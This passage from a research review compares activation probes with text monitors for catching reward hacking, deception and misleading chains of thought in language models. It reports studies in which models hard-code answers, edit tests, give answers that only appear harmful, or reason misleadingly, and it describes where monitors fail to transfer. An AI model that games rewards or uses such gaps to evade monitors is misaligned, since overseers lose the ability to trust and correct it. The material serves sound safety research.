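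Beigi and colleagues asked whether a model shows signs of learning to exploit its reward before it does so often. They looked for an ability they call PRIME, which has three parts: judging whether a program solves the task, predicting whether the reward tests will accept it, and identifying an exploit. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with three known loopholes in the reward tests. At regular points in training, they asked it about each part using the same set of programs, and two language models rated its answers from 0 to 5.

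The "direct probes" are questions put to the model and don't read its activations. Ratings for judging correctness passed a set threshold at about step 27, those for predicting acceptance at step 47, and those for identifying exploits at step 103, all before sustained hacking began at about step 164. A combined score, the share of hacked programs on which the model did well at all three, gave about 40 steps' warning.

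The PRIME score also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hack rate could. Where the model hacked in under 5% of attempts but had a high score, it hacked in 37% of attempts 20 steps later. Where it hacked in 15% to 30% of attempts but had a low score, the rate 20 steps later was 25%.

Beigi and colleagues built the activation probes from the same questions. They recorded the activation just before the model answered and computed a difference-in-means direction for each part, using the ratings as labels. On held-out examples, the AUROC was 0.86 for judging correctness, 0.90 for predicting acceptance and 0.85 for identifying exploits. It fell only slightly, to between 0.81 and 0.86, when they held out a whole type of exploit. The directions have some influence on the behaviour, since removing all three from the activations lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points. Removing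 them barely changed coding accuracy, although more programs failed the reward tests.

But the researchers took the directions from step 200, after hacking had become common, and then applied them to earlier points in training. An operator watching a new run would need directions from a previous one. The score also measures a model's ability to recognise exploits rather than its intention to use them, and an honest model that was good at reviewing code would have that ability too. When Beigi and colleagues rewarded the hidden tests, hacking nearly stopped, but the PRIME score stayed at about 0.73. The score is better suited to warning developers that a model could start hacking than to deciding whether a particular program is a hack.

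### Detecting shortcuts as the model writes them

HackTrace, the detector built by Jiang and colleagues, judges individual attempts. One version computes a linear score for each token from activations in two layers and averages the eight highest scores so far, which lets it run while the model is writing. Another version adds this score to the scores from two other activation detectors and from a classifier that checks 22 features of the finished files, such as whether the program contains the expected outputs.

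The researchers tested the detectors on problems not used in training. They calculated AUROC separately for each problem and averaged the results, because the model cheats more on some problems than others and a detector could otherwise score well by recognising the problem. The activation version reached 0.987, the file check alone 0.985, and the combined version 0.997. The activation version was better at finding hard-coded answers, and the file check was better at finding edited tests. The combined version caught 99% of shortcuts at a 1% false positive rate. The activation version already had an AUROC of 0.949 three quarters of the way through the model's final turn.

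These are the strongest results so far, but the detectors were trained on the same kinds of shortcut they were tested on. When the researchers excluded some kinds from training, AUROC on those kinds stayed at 0.99 for shortcuts in the program itself but fell to 0.76–0.82 for edited tests. In a different coding environment, one activation detector reached 0.917, but the version that had done best in the original environment reached only 0.634.

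### Monitors during training

Developers can also use a detector during training to discourage hacking. In the first benchmark to use the run_tests() environment, researchers compared three kinds of monitor: ground truth from the hidden tests, a linear probe, and a language-model judge. They either penalised flagged responses or left them out of training. Penalties based on ground truth kept hacking near zero. Leaving out every hack let hacking rise slightly, to 0.9%, because the model kept learning from responses that replaced the tests but also solved the problem. As in the GPT-4o-mini result, removing successful hacks did not remove the tendency to hack.

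In that benchmark, penalties based on the probe prevented hacking in all three runs, even though the probe was only 80% accurate during training. Simulated monitors with 90% accuracy, made by randomly flipping some of the correct labels, failed to prevent hacking in one run in three. But the probe had learned from examples of the same hack, and three runs are too few for firm conclusions.

Wong and colleagues extended the work to ten runs for each method and got a less favourable result. Their main probe was trained on related datasets from outside the environment, and their judge was a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, whose instructions didn't mention the loophole. Most runs still ended in hacking when the penalties were based on either one. Simulated monitors with random errors did as well or better, even when they were less accurate beforehand. A probe trained on hacks from earlier runs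 in the same environment did suppress the behaviour. The main probe's failure is discouraging for the transfer proposal, which resembles it more closely than it does the successful probe.

Even an imperfect monitor can make honesty score higher than hacking, provided the model can solve enough of the problems. Suppose a program earns 0.5 points if it runs and 3 more if it passes the tests, a flagged response loses 3 points, and the monitor is right 90% of the time. A hack then earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average. If the model can solve 35% of the problems, an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 points, so honesty scores higher. If it can solve only 10%, an honest attempt earns 0.5 points and hacking scores higher. This fits the finding by Wong and colleagues that adding easier problems reduced hacking. In the experiments by Wu and Tang, Phi-4-mini likewise stopped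 short of successful hacking when the problems were easier.

How much a penalty reduces cheating depends on its size too. Jiang and colleagues found that without a monitor, 82% to 91% of the solutions that passed the reward tests were cheating. Strong penalties based on HackTrace reduced this to between 1% and 5%, while the weakest penalty left it at 81%. Training a model against a detector can also make the detector less reliable.

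### Whether any study tested the proposal

The proposal needs a detector that learns from deception or neutral reasoning, with no examples of reward hacking, and then detects reward hacking. Only one of the four probe studies tested anything close to this.

| Study | Source of the training labels | What the test held out | Trained without reward hacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilhelm and colleagues | Whether the model had trained on hacks | Models trained on mixtures | No |
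| Wu and Tang | Sentences about shortcuts, deception and evaluation | Hacks in code, learned through reward | Yes for deception and evaluation; the shortcut sentences describe gaming a metric |
| Beigi and colleagues | Ratings of the model's own assessments of programs | New examples and a type of exploit | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | Attempted shortcuts | New problems, types of shortcut and environments | No |

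The deception direction, which comes closest to what the proposal needs, gave the weak result described above. That result is limited evidence against transfer because it came from 60 sentence pairs and two small models. None of the four studies trained on planted secrets or on reasoning unrelated to cheating.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* lists probes trained on known deceptive behaviour among the methods its researchers want to test against reward hacking. HackTrace offers a convenient way to run that test. Jiang and colleagues compared their detector with one that asks the model "Did you respond truthfully?", inserts the answer "Yes", and reads the activations at that answer. The comparison detector had an AUROC of up to 0.993, but its classifier was trained on labelled shortcuts. Researchers could replace that classifier with one trained only on lies, such as those in FIBS,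 or only on planted secrets, and test it on reward hacking without retraining it.

The comparison cases should include honest programs that fail the hidden tests, so that the detector cannot succeed by recognising bad code. Shortcuts that the model declares should form a separate group, because a lie detector should not flag them but a detector of the intention to game the tests should.

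## Whether activations reveal more than the model's text

A probe is worth using only if it adds to what a monitor can learn from the model's text. Anyone can find a hard-coded test answer by reading the program, or a false report about a customer's account by reading the conversation. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, direct comparisons of probes and text monitors have given mixed results. The results differ in large part because the text revealed more in some tests than in others.

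### The case for text monitors

A text monitor needs only the transcript, so a company that rents another developer's model can run one. A probe needs activations, which the developers of closed models rarely share. A user can make the same monitor look for lies, sabotage or flattery by changing its instructions, without labelled examples of each. The monitor can also quote the passage it flagged so that a person can check it, whereas a probe returns only a number. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, report results that favour probes, but acknowledge that human overseers may be unable to follow a probe's decisions.

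Text also preserves details that a single activation may lose. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested whether monitors could tell the true description of a conversation from false ones that differed by only one or two claims, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark". A language model that read the conversation ranked the true description above a false one 99.9% of the time. A general-purpose linear probe did so 66% of the time, and 59% of the time when given an activation from the wrong conversation. The test favours the language model somewhat, because Denamganaï used a similar model to discard unsuitable descriptions.

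The case for monitoring text is strongest on tasks that a model cannot do without writing out its steps. Defenders of probes reply that models don't always need to write their reasoning down. If a model works out a plan in its activations and never mentions it, a monitor that reads only the text has no direct evidence of the plan.

Probes also take much less computation than text monitors. The model has already computed its activations, so a linear probe on vectors of 4,096 numbers adds only about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token. A text monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion. A developer could run a probe on every reply and send only the highest-scoring 5% to a text monitor, but the monitor would then never read the bad replies that the probe missed.

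### When a simple check of the output is enough

One researcher tested whether a probe could give early warning of reward hacking in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. The researcher trained the model on arithmetic questions using GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The grader was deliberately flawed and also accepted the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. For 25 − 12 − 18, it accepted both the correct answer, −5, and 55.

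The model never found this loophole on its own, so the researcher printed the wrong value in the prompt as the answer from "a previous attempt", added an example of copying it, and made the sums longer. Within about five training steps, the model stopped doing arithmetic and copied the printed number.

A linear probe separated hacked answers from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.998. But comparing each answer with the number in the prompt made no errors, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. Just before the model began to write, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe's AUROC was only 0.565. The researcher also had to know the loophole to label the probe's training examples, and anyone who knows it can write the simpler check.

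A probe would be more useful against a hack that looks like honest work. To encourage such a hack, the researcher changed the grader to require several lines of working but not check that they were correct. The model almost never hacked, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. These were single training runs on one very small model, so they are weak evidence that disguised hacks are rare. In the much larger HackTrace experiments, a probe improved on a check of the finished files, at least for hard-coded answers.

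Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a similar problem when models write ordinary answers. They had small models write the conclusions of logical arguments, then used probes to predict from the activations whether each conclusion was correct. A classifier that used ten features of the visible answer, such as length, format and completeness, matched or beat the probes. On a 4-billion-parameter model, its AUROC was 0.947 under strict marking, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, so the form of an answer was a strong indicator of whether it was correct.

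The labelling method also mattered. Villuri and colleagues counted 15.7% of answers as correct when they looked for keywords, but two language-model judges marking strictly accepted only 5.5%. A keyword label depends partly on the wording of the answer, so a probe that detects wording can predict the label without detecting correctness. Such a probe can also pass a held-out test on new kinds of argument, because the keyword labels there have the same flaw.

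### Knowledge that the model does not express

To remove these clues, Villuri and colleagues asked models to judge conclusions instead of writing them. Each question gave premises and a conclusion, and the model answered YES or NO. Half the conclusions were valid, and the other half were invalid because of a single edit. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 questions, so its answers didn't distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones, but a linear probe on its activations did, with an AUROC of 0.964.

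The researchers used several controls to investigate where this score came from. The questions used 30 logical structures, and the researchers always tested the probe on a structure missing from its training data. When they removed the premises and left only the candidate conclusion, the AUROC fell to 0.817, which is still high because many of the invalid conclusions sounded implausible on their own. Some invalid conclusions used the same words as the valid ones but swapped who did what to whom. On these, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them, so it was also detecting something about the logic.

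The most revealing control used the model's output scores, which it gives to every possible word before choosing one. The margin is the score for YES minus the score for NO, and the model answers YES when the margin is above zero. If a valid conclusion has a margin of 6 and an invalid one has a margin of 4, the model answers YES to both, even though a threshold of 5 would separate them.

The margin between Qwen3-0.6B's scores for "Yes" and "No" was always above zero, but it ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. Moving the threshold raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81% without using activations. On models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the margin reached an AUROC of about 0.98, and the probe was only about 0.01 better. The output scores therefore contained most of the knowledge that was missing from the answers. The model's preference between "Yes" and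 "No" compared similarly well with the FIBS probes on hidden goals.

The probe had a larger advantage on a spatial task. An ant starts at (0, 0) and makes a series of moves, such as 3 units left and 2 up, and the model judges a statement about where it ends up. For the false statements, Villuri and colleagues used the true endpoints of other paths with the same number of moves, so the position alone could not show whether a statement was true. A probe that received the position without the path scored 0.500.

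On paths of two or three moves, the margin in Qwen3-0.6B had an AUROC of 0.59 and the probe 0.70. The activations thus contained information about the ant's position that the model's output scores did not fully reflect. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUROC fell to 0.54 and the probe's to 0.58, probably because the model could not keep track of the ant.

This is an advantage over the model's own answer but not over text monitors in general, since anyone can work out where the ant is by adding up the moves. The result is useful because it shows that a model can compute more than it expresses, and that researchers can measure the difference when they control for simpler explanations.

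### When written reasoning is a poor guide

In a test closer to safety monitoring, Chan and colleagues gave harmful requests to open reasoning models and tried to predict from the chain of thought whether the final reply would be safe. The reasoning could be misleading. In one example, the model noted that a request was illegal and that it should not help, then gave instructions anyway.

On one model and three sets of harmful requests, a linear probe trained on activations from the reasoning identified safe replies with F1 scores between 0.69 and 0.74. For each set, the best of several methods that read the text scored between 0.52 and 0.65. In a smaller test, the probe also did better than GPT-4.1, which received the same 100 labelled examples as the probe. The probe did better than seven graduate students too. The students who had studied the examples did worse than those who had not, apparently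 because they had learned to rely on irrelevant features such as the length of the reasoning.

The probe's advantage was less consistent when performance was measured over all thresholds, using the area under the precision–recall curve, than at the single threshold used for F1. Over all thresholds, a text classifier did better than the probe on a reasoning model based on Llama (0.61 against 0.54) and about equally well on one based on Qwen. The text monitor in the main comparisons was also GPT-4.1-nano, a small model given only instructions, and current monitors are much stronger.

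Answers can also mislead monitors. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* describes models that respond to harmful requests with answers that only appear harmful. These answers fooled every output-based monitor in the study, but linear probes detected them reliably. The researchers checked the probes on data with verifiable outcomes, so the labels did not depend on how harmful an answer sounded. An expert might still have noticed the flaws in the answers, so the monitors may have failed more because they lacked knowledge than because the text lacked evidence.

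A chain of thought can also continue long after the model has settled on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) stopped DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b at many points in their reasoning about multiple-choice questions and tried to predict the final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the activations so far, made the model answer immediately, and asked a text monitor which answer the reasoning had indicated.

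On MMLU, whose questions mostly require recall, the probe could often predict the final answer from the start of the reasoning, well before the monitor could. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, all methods began near chance and improved together. The researchers compared how the accuracy of the probe and the monitor rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. The two benchmarks differed less for gpt-oss-120b, at 0.435 and 0.227. These results support the view that text is more informative on tasks where the model needs to write out its reasoning.

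But Boppana and colleagues told the monitor to answer "N/A" until the reasoning indicated a choice, so that it would not solve the question itself. A monitor that solved an easy question itself would often predict the model's answer correctly, because both would be right. The experiment shows that the written reasoning concealed how early the model had decided, but it does not show that every text monitor would have failed to predict the decision. Making the model answer immediately also predicted its final answer well on MMLU, and this requires only the ability to run the model.

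The type of probe also mattered. Linear probes on single tokens performed near chance, so the researchers used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. A model may settle on an answer and leave little trace of it in the activations many tokens later. A concept-transfer probe that reads only the last token could therefore miss a decision to deceive made earlier in the reasoning.

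### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of activations and text needs objective labels, meaning ones that someone else could reproduce. A single run of the model often doesn't provide them. For example, if a model has an even chance of stopping its reasoning soon, one run labels the case at random. Ivanova and colleagues built a benchmark of nine chain-of-thought tasks, one of which is predicting when a model will stop. For that task, they continued each partial chain of thought 50 times and kept it only if at least 45 continuations agreed.

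The researchers also had to remove confounders, which are clues that correlate with the label. Long chains of thought are more likely to be near their end, so a method could predict stopping by measuring length. The researchers therefore matched the lengths of the positive and negative cases. In another task, the prompt mentions a Stanford professor's opinion, and the method must determine whether the model deferred to it. When some of these opinions were wrong, text monitors reached AUROCs above 0.96, often by checking whether the model's answer was right. The researchers then made every opinion correct to remove this shortcut.

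No method led on every task. The table gives results for six of the tasks on data unlike the methods' training examples.

| What the method had to predict | What happened on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|
| Whether the model would soon stop reasoning | Probes had AUROCs above 0.90; text monitors did worse than guessing |
| Whether Gemma 3 27B would use a command to delete itself after a user repeatedly rejected its answers | Two kinds of probe did best, but some text monitors ranked the cases about as well |
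| Whether a professor's hint had changed the answer | An attention probe did best; text monitors had led on familiar data |
| Whether the user's opinion had changed the answer | A word-frequency method held up best; probes and text monitors fell to chance |
| Whether the reasoning was unusually long for the question | Text monitors did well, and an attention probe was about as good |
| Whether the reasoning would make the model report more or less confidence than usual | Every method was near chance |

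Some of the probes' advantages over the text monitors came from the monitors' badly set thresholds. On the self-deletion task, for example, the monitors' scores contained a similar signal to the probes', but their thresholds were in the wrong place. On the stopping task, however, the monitors' scores contained little signal. They predicted that the model would stop in at least 93% of unfamiliar cases, but it stopped in 50%.

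The overall results are also not a fair estimate of how probes and text monitors compare in practice. The researchers looked for tasks on which text monitors fell short, and they explain that most of the tasks are unlike real use because text monitors already do well on realistic ones. Probes also learned from hundreds or thousands of examples, while the monitors had a handful at most. A developer without labelled examples of deception would not have that advantage when using a probe.

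### When a probe can add information

The first requirement is that the text leaves the label uncertain. Let *T* be the text, *A* the activations and *Y* the label. Information theory writes the uncertainty about *Y* that remains after reading *T* as *H*(*Y* | *T*), measured in bits. The information that the activations add is

*I*(*Y*; *A* | *T*) = *H*(*Y* | *T*) − *H*(*Y* | *T*, *A*)

Uncertainty cannot be negative, so the activations can add at most *H*(*Y* | *T*). They can add up to one bit if the text leaves a 50% chance that a statement is a lie, up to about 0.47 bits if it leaves a 10% chance, and nothing if it leaves no doubt. Denamganaï proves the same result for written explanations of activations.

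The identical denials from the Bird Labs model and its honest counterpart meet this requirement. The two models have different weights, so their activations can differ on the same text.

The formula assumes a reader who can work out everything the text implies, which real monitors cannot always do. The text of a knapsack problem determines the best solution, but a weak monitor may be unable to find it. A probe on a model that has solved the problem could help. A better text monitor could also help, so the probe's advantage here is less durable than one that depends on information missing from the text.

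Researchers also need labels from a source other than the text, because labels taken from the transcript count a lie as honest when the text doesn't reveal it. Denamganaï avoided this by having Qwen2.5-7B answer multiple-choice questions twice, once with a hint and once without, and with no chain of thought either time. Suppose the model answers B without a hint. If it answers D when a professor recommends D, the hint changed its answer. If it answers B when the professor recommends B, the hint made no difference. In both cases the transcript contains a hint followed by the answer it recommends, so researchers need the run without the hint to tell them apart.

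A linear probe distinguished these cases with an AUROC of 0.73 on MMLU questions, and 0.87 when Denamganaï repeated the test on Gemma-3-12B. Tools that describe activations in words recovered very little of this information.

Even with good labels, the comparison needs a strong text baseline. In this test, every hint that changed an answer pointed to a wrong option, while the other hints usually pointed to the right one. A monitor with access to the correct answers could therefore flag an answer as caused by the hint whenever the hinted option was wrong. On the MMLU questions, this rule has an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.73 for the probe on Qwen, even though the rule uses no information about the model.

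Denamganaï therefore looked separately at questions that Qwen would have answered wrongly without help. All the hints on these questions pointed to wrong options, so the rule scored 0.5, but the probe scored 0.84. The sample was small (95% interval 0.67 to 0.96). The 0.84 is still better evidence for the probe than the higher score on all questions, because knowledge of the right answers cannot explain it.

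A developer who already has a text monitor could also compare its performance with and without a probe's scores. Denamganaï describes earlier work that did this for deception and found only a weak improvement. A probe that performs worse than the monitor overall could still be useful if it catches cases the monitor misses.

Deception tests rarely meet all these requirements. Apollo Research, which developed the probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, wants to try probes where deception is not obvious from the transcript, such as on models that deliberately underperform without writing out a chain of thought. Researchers could label those cases by comparing the model's answers with its answers to the same questions when it has no reason to underperform. The text baseline should account for each question's difficulty, since a wrong answer to an easy question is already suspicious.
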